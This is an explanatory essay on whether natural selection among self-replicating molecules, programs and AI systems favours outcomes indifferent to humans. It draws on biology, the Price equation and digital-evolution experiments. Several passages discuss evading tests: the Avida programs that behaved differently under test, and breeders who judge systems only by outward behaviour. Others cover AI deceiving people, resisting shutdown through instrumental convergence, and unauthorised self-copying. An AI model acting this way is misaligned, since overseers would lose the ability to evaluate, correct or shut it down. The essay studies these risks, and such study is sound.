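# Natural selection among self-replicating artificial systems, and whether it favours outcomes indifferent to humans

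## What natural selection requires and what "indifferent to humans" means

In natural selection, variants that leave more copies of themselves come to make up more of a population. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, but programs, AI models and conceivably whole factories can also leave copies that vary. Several writers therefore expect natural selection to shape artificial systems, and some expect the results to be bad for people. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among developers and their customers will tend to favour selfish AI agents. Proponents of a more drastic argument, substrate needs convergence, expect self-sustaining machinery to evolve until it has made the Earth suit its own material needs, killing organic life in the process.

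Whether natural selection will act on artificial systems is a separate question from whether it will favour traits that harm people, and a yes to the first does not imply a yes to the second. Every breed of dog, for example, came from variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. But as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?*, their reply to Hendrycks, breeders used those same ingredients to make many dogs meek and obedient.

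### Lewontin's conditions

A replicator is anything that gets copied and whose own features affect how often that happens, such as a gene, a virus or a program. Something else can do the copying, as cells do for viruses and engineers do for AI models. A variant's fitness is the average rate at which it leaves copies in a given environment. Fitness is defined as an average to exclude the effects of luck. If a flood drowns one strain and spares another by chance, the surviving strain's share of the population grows even though it is no fitter than before. Biologists call this kind of change drift.

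The rate of reproduction also matters, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith showed with a simple case in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). In his example, every individual of types A and B splits into exactly two, but A splits every day and B every second day. After ten days, one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32, even though every individual that split had the same number of offspring. Counting offspring per parent would not show A's advantage, and this matters when the replicators are programs, because the main difference between them may be speed.

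The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions. In the slightly revised form that he gave later, they are:

1. **Variation.** The members of a population differ.
2. **Inheritance.** Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
3. **Differences in fitness.** Some variants leave more offspring than others, sooner or later.

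Lewontin's 1970 account of natural selection required fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring. Godfrey-Smith objects that this is too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring this year, and height runs in families, the population gets taller even if height has no effect on reproduction next year.

Lewontin's conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through genes or imitation. They do not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation does not have to be random. The conditions still hold if engineers design every variant.

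The minimal conditions for natural selection are easy to meet, and AI development probably meets them already. Hendrycks argues that it does because AI agents differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new agents by modifying or imitating old ones, and the more useful agents spread further. Boudry and Friederich accept this but object that the minimal definition tells us very little, since a process can meet it fully, as bacteria do, or only barely. Most computer viruses, for instance, copy themselves at different rates but have no source of new variation, so selection soon has no differences left to act on. AI lineages also borrow freely from one another and change in large, designed steps, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps through descent.

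Philosophers still argue about whether all three conditions are necessary. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, simulated two types of unit that never reproduce. The model wiped out every unit at regular intervals, but each had already altered its surroundings so that new units of its type were more likely to form there. The type that altered its surroundings more came to predominate. The dispute about AI requires only that the three conditions together are sufficient, other things being equal. That qualification allows for drift and for any process that changes offspring in the opposite direction to selection.

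### The Price equation

The American scientist George Price found a way to write both parts of that down. For any measurable trait,

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, such as its height, running speed or number of bites. The individual's fitness is w, and the population's average fitness is w̄. The covariance of fitness and the trait, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no linear association. Δz is the difference between a parent's value and the average value of its offspring, and E(wΔz) is the average of that difference with each parent weighted by its fitness. The first term represents change due to selection, and the second, which biologists call transmission, represents all other change.

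The derivation is short. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, starts with types, where type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the parents and has trait value zᵢ. Its descendants make up a fraction qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the next generation and have average trait value zᵢ′. The change in the mean is then Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ. Add and subtract Σqᵢ′zᵢ, and it splits into two sums:

Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

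Put qᵢwᵢ/w̄ in place of qᵢ′, and the first sum becomes Cov(w, z)/w̄ and the second E(wΔz)/w̄.

No step involves genes, cells or life, and Price intended this generality. Frank quotes him as saying that the mathematics applies "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general". In *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), a manuscript from about 1971, he hoped for a single model of chemical, sociological and genetical selection.

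The equation is general because it follows from definitions alone, and some biologists think this makes it empty, like a footballer's advice that to win you should score one more goal than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning football needs to hear exactly that. The equation defines selection but doesn't forecast its results. It can support a yes to the first question, whether selection can act on machines, but it can't answer the second until somebody finds out which traits correlate with fitness.

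### How fast a small advantage spreads

Take a variant that makes up 1 in 1,000 of a large population and grows 1% faster per generation than the rest. At the start there is one of it for every 999 others. Each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.01, so the variant reaches half the population when 1.01 to the power t equals 999, where t is the number of generations:

t = ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694

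With generations of 20 years, as in humans, that takes about 13,900 years; with generations of one day, 1.9 years; and with generations of one minute, eleven and a half hours. Hendrycks relies on this when he says that the number of generations matters and absolute time does not. Stronger selection greatly reduces the number of generations needed. Lewontin cites a gene in evening primroses whose pollen outcompetes its rival's by 2.7 to 1, and at that ratio the same increase would take about seven generations.

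The Price equation shows how fast the variant spreads at each moment. If the variant is scored as z = 1 and everything else as z = 0, the mean of z is the variant's share. In the first generation, that share rises by about 0.001 of a percentage point. At the halfway mark it rises by about 0.25 of a percentage point per generation, some 250 times as fast, so an evolving trait can look negligible for most of its history.

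This generously assumes that the advantage stays constant for 694 generations, that the copies inherit it reliably, and that the variant exists in the first place. A population of perfect copies does not evolve, even with one-minute generations. A variant with a 1% advantage that starts as a single copy will usually die out by chance before the advantage has much effect.

### Harm, indifference and hostility

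Now let z be the harm that a system does to people. The answer to the second question then depends on the sign of one covariance.

Selection favours harm that raises fitness. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions, which often kill cubs that other males have fathered. The mothers become ready to mate sooner, the killers father more cubs, and a gene for sparing all cubs would become rarer. If harm makes no difference to fitness, selection does not act on it. The level of harm then changes through drift, mutation or design, and selection does not bring it back down if it rises. Selection works against harm that lowers fitness. Owners put down biting dogs or stop them from breeding, and a parasite that kills its host too soon loses its means of spreading.

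The covariance doesn't show *why* harm and fitness go together. Sometimes harm rises only because it is linked to another trait that selection favours, which biologists call a correlated response. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, raises one such concern. Breeding has made animals easier to control over thousands of years, but developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which may also help a system deceive people and escape their control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, denies that greater ability brings any drive to escape. Whether the two traits are linked is an empirical question that the equation can't settle.

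A human-indifferent outcome is the outcome of a process in which human welfare has no influence on what spreads. One test is to imagine people faring better or worse with everything else held fixed. If the same variants would spread either way, the process is indifferent to humans. The term does not imply any attitude, hostile or otherwise. A weed that shades out wheat spreads because it catches the light, and the farmer's hunger has no effect on it. The growth that helps the weed spread may also cause people to starve. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI can harm people in the same way, because people and machines need some of the same resources and an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert some that people cannot live without.

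The lions differ because they gain their advantage from their victims' deaths. This is about as close to hostility as selection gets, though Hendrycks stresses that it requires no malice. An artificial counterpart would be a system that spread *because* it disabled the people trying to switch it off. Indifference is a weaker claim than hostility and so easier to establish, but it also implies less about harm. Lichen on a roof, for example, spreads without regard to human welfare, and few people mind.

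Indifference can also end. Once the farmer responds to a weed's harm by weeding, that harm lowers the weed's fitness, and human welfare again affects which plants grow. This depends on the farmer having a good enough hoe. Weeding that misses some plants favours those that are hardest to spot.

### Kin selection and group selection

Selection can favour helping as well as harming, even when helping reduces the helper's own fitness. Kin selection is the spread of a trait through its benefits to relatives, who tend to carry the same trait. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule says that a helpful act spreads when rb > c, where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, meaning how much more alike they are than two random members of the population. For full siblings r is one half, so the recipient must gain more than twice what the helper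 loses. Group selection is the spread of a trait because groups with more of it outgrow other groups, even if it holds individuals back within each group. The level of selection is the kind of unit (gene, cell, organism or group) whose differences in reproduction drive a change. Gardner shows that the Price equation yields both kin and group selection, by dividing the same covariance in two ways, and concludes that the long dispute between their supporters was over almost nothing. Others still dispute the equivalence. Copies of one program can be close relatives in Hamilton's sense, so selection could favour copies that help one another. But people carry none of the program's heritable traits, so kin selection would not favour helping them. Selection would favour helping people only if it brought the programs some other advantage, for example because they depended on people or because people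 controlled copying.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Two scenarios for how AI might evolve differ in whether humans control copying. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria of success and control which systems leave copies. In an ecosystem scenario, systems spread in an open environment and no one sets the criteria. The terms come from an abstract by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. Boudry and Friederich had earlier drawn much the same distinction, between domestication and going feral, also based on control of reproduction. By that standard, house cats are half domesticated at best, since most of them choose their own mates. A feral AI would be a system that began under human control and now reproduces outside it.

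AI systems can be dangerous even when humans act as their breeders. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this, giving the example of an army that breeds AI systems for lethality and so produces thoroughly domesticated weapons. In a breeder scenario, somebody's wishes influence what spreads, but those wishes need not match the welfare of people in general. Breeders also make mistakes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that testers can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

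The distinction is also blurry. When thousands of users modify and pass on a freely available model, Müller and his co-authors lean towards calling that an ecosystem, while Boudry leans towards calling it a great many breeders. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but think regulators cannot act on it until somebody makes it measurable.

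### Selection and an agent's own reasoning

Another well-known argument for expecting AI systems to protect themselves does not depend on evolution. A capable system with almost any goal could work out that it will not reach the goal if someone switches it off. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Researchers call the general idea instrumental convergence, because different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

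Both arguments end with a system that resists being shut down, but they propose different causes, and different evidence bears on them. One attributes the resistance to the system's own reasoning, which could appear in a single system with no ancestors or rivals but requires goals and enough understanding to see what stands in their way. The other attributes it to selection, which can work without goals or understanding, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. Selection needs a population, heritable differences and many rounds of copying, so the trait should become more common or more pronounced over the generations. Boudry applies this test to deception by current language models. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive models to have outcompeted honest ones over many generations, whereas developers who notice deception usually train against it.

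Each can contribute to the other, though. A system that decided through reasoning to copy itself might start a population on which selection could act, and Müller and colleagues fear roughly this sequence. They also grant that the unauthorised self-copying researchers have so far recorded in AI systems "is not yet a consequence of evolution".

That concession is a good reason to begin with biology. Nobody has yet watched AI systems evolve in the open for thousands of generations, but genes, viruses and cells have been evolving for billions of years. Biologists have measured some of the results, including cases in which selection ruined the host or the habitat and cases in which it stopped short of that. Analogies from those cases to AI are only as good as the features they share, so the same three questions apply to every case, living or artificial: who or what controls reproduction, what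 the replicators depend on to keep copying, and whether the harm they do reduces their own spread.

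## Molecules and programs that copy themselves in the laboratory

### Spiegelman's RNA

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. An enzyme called a replicase copies its genes, which are made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The RNA carries instructions for the virus's protein coat and for part of the replicase, and the virus needs both inside a bacterium. In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman's laboratory at the University of Illinois purified the replicase and used it to copy Qβ's RNA in a test tube, without cells. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to the RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible.

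The experimenters put some of the RNA into a tube with replicase and the building blocks of RNA, kept it at 35°C for 20 minutes, and used 0.02 ml of the 0.25 ml mixture to start the next tube. They made 74 transfers this way. Nobody picked out particular molecules, so a variant's share of the next tube depended only on how common it had become in the last one. After the first 13 reactions they shortened the copying time in steps, eventually to 5 minutes, which put slow-copying molecules at a greater disadvantage.

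After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce a working virus. The rate of copying jumped between the eighth and ninth transfers. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. The replicase was now making RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight, and because each molecule was 17% as long as the original, the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast (2.6/0.17 ≈ 15).

The RNA lost all its original genes. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, this happened because the tubes contained no machinery for turning genes into proteins, which made the genes a burden. The RNA kept the stretches that the replicase needs to recognise and copy it. Selection removes functions that are no longer needed in the environment, and it does so quickly when, as here, every unneeded letter slows copying. A useless function that did not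 slow copying would also decay, but only as fast as mutations damaged it. When Walter and Strunk later put a DNA molecule through 100 rounds of a similar procedure, it shrank for the same reason.

The ability to make a virus can represent anything an outside party might want from a replicator. Mills and colleagues controlled almost everything about the RNA's reproduction, including the enzyme, the temperature and the timing, but the RNA still lost this ability within five transfers because none of these conditions made copying depend on it. If they had discarded every tube that failed to produce working virus, the RNA would presumably have kept most of its genes.

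### The error threshold

Qβ's genes disappeared because shorter molecules copied faster. But a long sequence can also disappear while it is the fittest in the population, if copying is inaccurate enough. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Take a sequence of L letters that produces σ copies, accurate or not, for every copy that the average mutant produces, and let μ be the chance of an error at each letter. A copy comes out perfect with probability (1 − μ)^L, which is close to e^(−μL) when μ is small. The sequence holds its place only if its *perfect* copies outnumber the copies that a mutant makes, so σe^(−μL) must be greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the error threshold:

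L < ln(σ)/μ

Suppose that copying goes wrong at 1 letter in 100 and the best sequence reproduces ten times as fast as its mutants. The limit is then ln(10)/0.01, or about 230 letters. A sequence of 100 letters is safe: about 37% of its copies are perfect, 10 × 0.37 is well above 1, and it settles at roughly 30% of the population. At 200 letters only 13% of the copies are perfect and it settles at about 4%. At 250 letters it dies out, although it still reproduces ten times as fast as everything around it. Making the sequence a hundred times as fast as its mutants would only double the limit, to about 460 letters, whereas cutting the error rate to a tenth would raise it to 2,300. (The model simplifies by treating all mutants as equally bad and assuming that none of them mutates back.)

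In the Price equation, the covariance term is positive for this sequence throughout, but the transmission term outweighs it. So natural selection can fail to preserve even a trait it strongly favours if inheritance is poor.

Laurent, Peliti and Lacoste (2019), in *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection*, use the error threshold to make sense of Spiegelman's result. But in his tubes the shortened mutants copied faster than the original, so σ was below 1 and its logarithm was negative, which means no length would have been short enough to save the original. More accurate copying would have made deletions rarer and so delayed the loss of Qβ's genes, but it would not have prevented it. Similarly, error correction in computer files can make μ tiny, but it does not protect a function that slows copying.

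### RNA parasites and compartments

Because Spiegelman's group supplied the replicase, an RNA that lost the gene for it suffered no disadvantage. Norikazu Ichihashi and his collaborators in Japan later built a system in which they supplied the machinery for making proteins, but the replicase gene had to be carried by RNAs, called hosts. *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) describes how parasites arise from hosts. A copying error deletes part of the replicase gene but leaves both ends of the molecule, which the replicase recognises. The shortened RNA is a parasite, copied by replicase made from other molecules' genes.

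A parasite has no gene left to preserve, so it can lose still more letters, and each loss speeds up its copying. *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules* calls this "survival of the shortest". If the parasites crowd out the hosts, the replicase runs out and all copying stops. In a well-mixed tube, this harms all the parasites equally, including any that copied slowly and did less damage, so faster parasites keep outgrowing slower ones until copying stops.

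Dividing the mixture into small droplets mostly confines a parasite's harm to the molecules in its own droplet. Droplets that contain more hosts produce more RNA, so selection acts between droplets as well as within them.

Matsumura, Kun and colleagues (2016), in *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*, tested how much the droplets themselves contribute. They used a ribozyme, which is an RNA that acts as an enzyme. This one cut another molecule and so made it glow orange. The experimenters supplied the replicase, so the ribozyme's activity did nothing for its copying. They then compared three treatments, each starting with about 1.5 million molecules:

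- In an undivided mixture, shorter and faster parasites drove the ribozyme out by the fourth round.
- In about a million droplets, pooled after three hours of copying and then divided again, it lasted until about the seventh round.
- In the same kind of droplets, with a machine that kept only those glowing orange, it survived. In the ninth round more than 86% of the droplets in which RNA had multiplied still contained working ribozymes. Without sorting, the figure was below 0.05%.

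Separating the RNA into droplets only slowed the loss of the ribozyme. The ribozyme survived when its activity determined which droplets supplied the next round, which is much the same remedy as discarding Spiegelman's non-infectious tubes. Sorting droplets this way also restored a ribozyme that was already outnumbered. When there were four parasites for every ribozyme at the start, and the parasite replicated 1.46 times as fast, sorting raised the ribozyme's share of the RNA from 19% to 92% in three rounds.

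Parasites survived the sorting, but it favoured those that copied more slowly. In the model that Matsumura and colleagues fitted to their results, the parasite that took over the undivided mixture copied 1.6 times as fast as the ribozyme, while the most common parasite in the sorted droplets copied only 1.18 times as fast. Parasites that copied much faster left too little ribozyme for their droplet to glow, so the machine discarded it.

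The sorting machine acted as a breeder, but early life had no breeder. Laurent and colleagues therefore modelled a system without sorting, in which hosts copy both themselves and parasites, and parasites cannot multiply without hosts. Hosts survive in this model, but they remain common only if droplets start with about one molecule each. With more, most hosts share a droplet with a parasite. Matsumura and colleagues had measured a similar effect. The ribozyme made up 83% of the RNA when droplets started with 0.6 molecules on average, and 28% when they started with 6.9.

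Mizuuchi and colleagues let their host RNA replicate in droplets for 240 five-hour rounds without any sorting. After each round they diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones and stirred hard, so that droplets merged and split at random. During the first 120 rounds, host and parasite numbers swung irregularly as one lineage displaced another. Later the swings became regular, and three host lineages and two parasite lineages persisted through roughly the last 50 rounds. By then, the replicase of one host lineage copied all five. Two repeat runs that branched off at round 76 also ended in coexistence, though with different mutations.

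A more recent experiment with the same kind of system went the other way. Yukawa and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*, moved some of the RNA to an automated reactor that diluted the droplets more often, and ran it for 5,000 hours, or about 1,600 generations. Diversity fell and the RNA repeatedly went extinct. They put the loss of diversity down mainly to shorter reaction times, and the extinctions to highly competitive parasites combined with the dominance of hosts that replicated poorly. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) gives more weight to frequent mixing, which lowered the concentration of host RNA and may have let harmful mutations build up through drift. Droplets contain parasites, then, only if they stay separate for long enough. (Multicellular bodies face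 a related problem with their own cells, and have more elaborate ways of suppressing competition.)

### Von Neumann's automaton

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann considered how a machine could build another machine like itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes his design, which has three parts: a constructor, which builds whatever a tape describes from available parts; a copier, which duplicates the tape; and a controller, which runs the other two. To reproduce, the machine builds a new constructor, copier and controller from the description on its tape, then copies the tape and puts the copy into the new machine. Because the machine uses the tape first as instructions and then as data to copy, the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would need its own description, and so on without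 end. Offspring inherit any change to the tape that leaves the machinery working, so the design also allows for evolution.

Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical size could build only machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones could build machines as complex as themselves or more so. This would allow complexity to increase, but his argument gives no reason to think an increase is likely. Spiegelman's RNA became simpler because simpler molecules copied faster.

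Zhang and colleagues point out that copying a computer file is not self-reproduction in von Neumann's sense, because the operating system does the copying. Qβ's RNA fails the same test without its replicase, the enzyme that copies it. All the programs described below also fail, because they run on simulated machines that they did not build and cannot repair.

### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described a simulated computer called Tierra, in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It had 80 instructions and only measured its length, claimed a free block of memory of that size and copied itself there. The memory held 60,000 instructions. Random errors occurred during copying and in the memory itself, and when space ran out Tierra deleted programs, generally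 the oldest first.

Programs of 45 instructions that had lost the copying procedure soon appeared. Tierra let programs read and run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so a 45-instruction program could reproduce by running the copying procedure of a longer neighbour. Like the shortened RNA, it was a parasite that could not reproduce alone and spread because it had so little code to copy. When parasites became too common, they had fewer hosts whose code they could run, and their numbers fell.

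Hosts with 79 instructions, which the 45-instruction parasites could not use, then spread, followed by parasites that overcame this resistance. Programs that Ray called hyperparasites appeared later and were about as long as the ancestor. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's copying procedure, it lost control of its processor, which from then on made copies of the hyperparasite. The parasites died out in these runs. Programs with 61 instructions then spread, though they could reproduce only when similar programs were nearby, and 27-instruction cheats that exploited them followed. The shortest program that could reproduce unaided had 22 instructions, about a quarter of the ancestor's length.

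Ray designed none of these strategies, but he designed the world that favoured them. Parasites could exist only because programs could run each other's code, and short programs had an advantage only because of how Tierra shared out processor time. Ray could change that rule to favour long programs. But parasites do not depend on the details of Tierra. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, started a different software system with a single hand-designed replicator, and short parasites appeared almost immediately. The replicators evolved a way to slow replication, which reduced the parasites' speed advantage.

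### Avida, and programs that behaved differently under test

One would expect replicators to shrink when only copying speed matters. Avida, a successor to Tierra, also rewards programs for performing logical operations on numbers. Each program has its own protected memory, and those that perform the operations get extra processor time, so they reproduce faster.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, used Avida to test whether evolution could produce a complicated function from simple ones. They started 50 populations, each with room for 3,600 programs, from an ancestor of 50 instructions that could copy itself but perform no logical operations. They rewarded nine operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest was EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit, and it evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. They then ran another 50 populations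 in which only EQU was rewarded, and it evolved in none of them. EQU had evolved by building on the simpler operations, which selection preserved only when they were rewarded.

Selection built up useful functions in Avida because performing them led to more copies. It would have removed such functions from Spiegelman's RNA, where performing them did not lead to more copies.

Charles Ofria, one of the experimenters, later tried to use that dependence to study evolution without any improvement in the rate of replication. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes the attempt. Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level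 for a while and then began to rise again.

Ofria had been using the same inputs in every test. Some programs had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating when they received them, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. He changed the test inputs to resemble those in the main population. Replication rates still rose, because programs evolved to perform the speed-boosting operations only some of the time, at random. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of appearing slow in the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main population and removing any program that replicated faster than its ancestors.

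These tiny programs were not aware of being tested. But Ofria had deleted every mutant that looked fast in his tests, which favoured mutants that were slow there and fast elsewhere. This is about the clearest small-scale case of the worry, mentioned in Section 1, that people who breed AI systems can judge them only by outward behaviour. It also suggests a remedy, since measuring speed in the programs' own world worked after testing it elsewhere had failed twice. That was easy for Ofria because he could see everything that happened in that world and delete any program in it.

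### Replicators from random code

Both Ray and the Avida team wrote their first replicator by hand. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started without one. They filled a simulation with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a simple language with ten instructions. The simulation repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and cut it in half again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, so one that happened to write its own bytes over its partner's had reproduced. The simulation had no fitness function, which is a formula for scoring programs and choosing which to keep.

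Replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs. In a separate set of 1,000 runs lasting only 128 rounds, they took over in three, so the random starting programs rarely included a successful replicator. When the experimenters planted a single working replicator, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. In most of the other runs, it presumably didn't survive long enough to spread, since a partner's code or a mutation can easily destroy a lone copy.

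Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another, and that random mutation contributes little. Newer work by Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the same researchers, contradicts this. In *BFF*, they built a detector that finds individual replicators before they spread. It runs a program against random partners for five generations, repeats this several times, and checks whether most of the program's bytes survive. In the soup, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million for purely random programs. But when Knierim and colleagues drew half of the random bytes from the language's instructions, a replicator appeared after only about 450,000 programs, without any interaction. A replicator still needs interaction to take over the soup.

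Whether replicators arise also depends heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a language with a single instruction, SUBLEQ, and a variant of it. The shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes in SUBLEQ and 25 in the variant. No replicator arose in either, even after billions of executions, although planted ones often took over quickly. Length can also make it harder for a replicator to persist once it exists. In Coreworld, a system from 1990, replicators of just two instructions often took over, while a more complex one that the experimenters planted died out from its own copying errors, broadly as Eigen's threshold predicts.

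An AI model takes up many billions of bytes, so one is unlikely to arise this way, and it doesn't need to, because people already copy AI models. The more relevant finding for AI is that once something in the soup could copy itself, it spread, even though nobody had made copying a goal.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave the programs in such a soup useful work to do. They divided about half a million random 32-byte programs, written for the Z80, a real microprocessor, among 32 niches and gave each niche a polynomial to calculate. A program that calculated it correctly was certain to interact with another program in that round, unless the experimenters also penalised it for running time. A program that failed had a 30% chance of interacting. Success therefore gave a program more opportunities to reproduce,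 but the program still had to copy itself.

The first replicators to spread filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions. As they took over, the number of polynomials the population could solve fell, because they had no room for mathematics and overwrote programs that could do it. Later replicators used a more powerful copying instruction and needed only a few bytes. As they spread, they left room for other code, and the number of solved tasks recovered and kept rising. The compact replicators also spread when there were no tasks, because mutations damaged them less often, but tasks sped up the change considerably. This soup therefore behaved like Spiegelman's tubes for a while, even though solving tasks brought an advantage from the start. A reward for a function preserves it only if replicators have room for both the function and the copying.

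In a further experiment, Cicala and colleagues made a program less likely to interact the longer its calculation took. Programs evolved that distinguished the test from an ordinary interaction and ran fewer instructions during the test. These programs still had to give the right answer and only saved time, whereas Ofria's had used the distinction to hide something. Both sets of programs evolved the ability to detect a test, although the experimenters had not asked for it in either case.

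### Core War with a language model

Random mutation mostly breaks programs, which is one reason evolved programs have stayed small. A language model can propose changes that make sense. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Digital Red Queen*, using Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs called warriors, which share one block of memory, usually 8,000 cells, and try to make each other crash. Warriors typically scatter lethal instructions through the memory, search for the enemy before striking, or make many copies of themselves.

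In the simplest version of the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote and then modified warriors, and an algorithm kept the best warrior of each of several behavioural types. Kumar and colleagues did this separately against each of 294 human-written warriors. Between them, the evolved warriors beat or drew with 96% of the human ones. A warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% on average. But the evolved warriors were specialists, and a single one beat or drew with only 28% of the human warriors.

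In the main experiment, each round produced a new warrior to defeat the winners of earlier rounds. The experimenters ran 96 such lineages from different starting points. Over the rounds, the warriors did better against human-written opponents they had not faced before. They also came to behave more alike across lineages, although their code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak and appeared only when the experimenters combined many runs. If the pattern is general, selection may favour similar behaviour in AI systems with quite different designs, as it has produced eyes in both insects and mammals.

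Warriors harm each other because the scoring rewards it. In every time step the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points, so a warrior that destroys its only opponent doubles its score per step. As with the infanticidal lions in section 1, the advantage comes from the harm to the victim. In Core War, though, the experimenters created that advantage by choosing the scoring, and their algorithm decided which warriors to develop further. Even a warrior that fills the memory with copies of itself leaves descendants only if the algorithm keeps it. Judged by who controls reproduction, Core War with a language model is a breeder scenario, though its breeders set out to produce good fighters.

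### Closed worlds

Core War's programs run on an artificial machine in an artificial language and can't do anything outside it. Kumar and colleagues recommend the game for this isolation, which makes experiments safe. But the isolation also removes much of what concerns people about AI. A program in Tierra could not damage Ray's computer, use up the electricity or persuade him to buy more memory. Spiegelman's RNA received fresh replicase at every transfer, however many molecules the last tube had produced. When replicators can't harm what they depend on, an experiment can't test whether such harm would limit their spread. The RNA hosts and parasites are the main exception, since they could exhaust the supply of replicase. Those experiments produced stable coexistence under one set of conditions and repeated extinction under another.

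The programs are also very small, with a few dozen instructions or bytes, which is enough to recognise a fixed set of test inputs but not to form a plan or a model of the experimenter. We can therefore learn a lot from these results about selection without understanding, but almost nothing about selection among systems that understand. A language model that proposes mutations brings understanding to the process, but the warriors themselves still have none. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, is also far behind the models of late 2026. However, Kumar and colleagues tried larger models in preliminary tests and saw no significant improvement, so the game itself may have limited performance.

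Innovation in these worlds tends to level off. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting". In *Digital Red Queen* the warriors' behaviour changed less and less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this, because each new opponent joins a growing list and so changes the target less than the previous one did. Cicala and colleagues found that populations working on a single hard task in isolation got stuck, even when partial progress was rewarded, and that the harder tasks were solved only when programs occasionally crossed between niches with different tasks. This suggests that innovation levels off at least partly because the environments offer too little variety. If so, it would be a mistake to count on the same levelling off in a setting as large and varied as the internet. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity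 can arise in an open-ended digital world, and nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle it.

None of these systems contains people, so harm to humans is zero for every molecule and program in this section and cannot covary with fitness. The closest substitutes are functions that people outside the systems wanted: a working virus, an orange glow, a correct polynomial. These survived where copying depended on them and there was room for them, and disappeared where copying didn't depend on them. Unlike the hosts of a disease, however, a polynomial cannot suffer or fight back when programs stop calculating it.

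## Pathogens: when selection favours harming the host

Parasites need living hosts, so the harm they do can reduce their own spread. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry gives this as a reason to be calm about feral AI. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but notes that parasites "almost never kill off their host populations" and that viruses often become less lethal over time. Both generalisations hold up fairly well in biology, but they are reassuring about AI only if they hold for reasons that also apply to AI.

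### The trade-off between harm and transmission

As with the RNA parasites in a well-mixed tube, a strain that spreads faster replaces one that spreads more slowly, even if both will run short of hosts later. Early theorists went further than Boudry and expected parasites to evolve until they did no harm at all. According to *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution*, they reasoned that harming the host is a poor long-term strategy.

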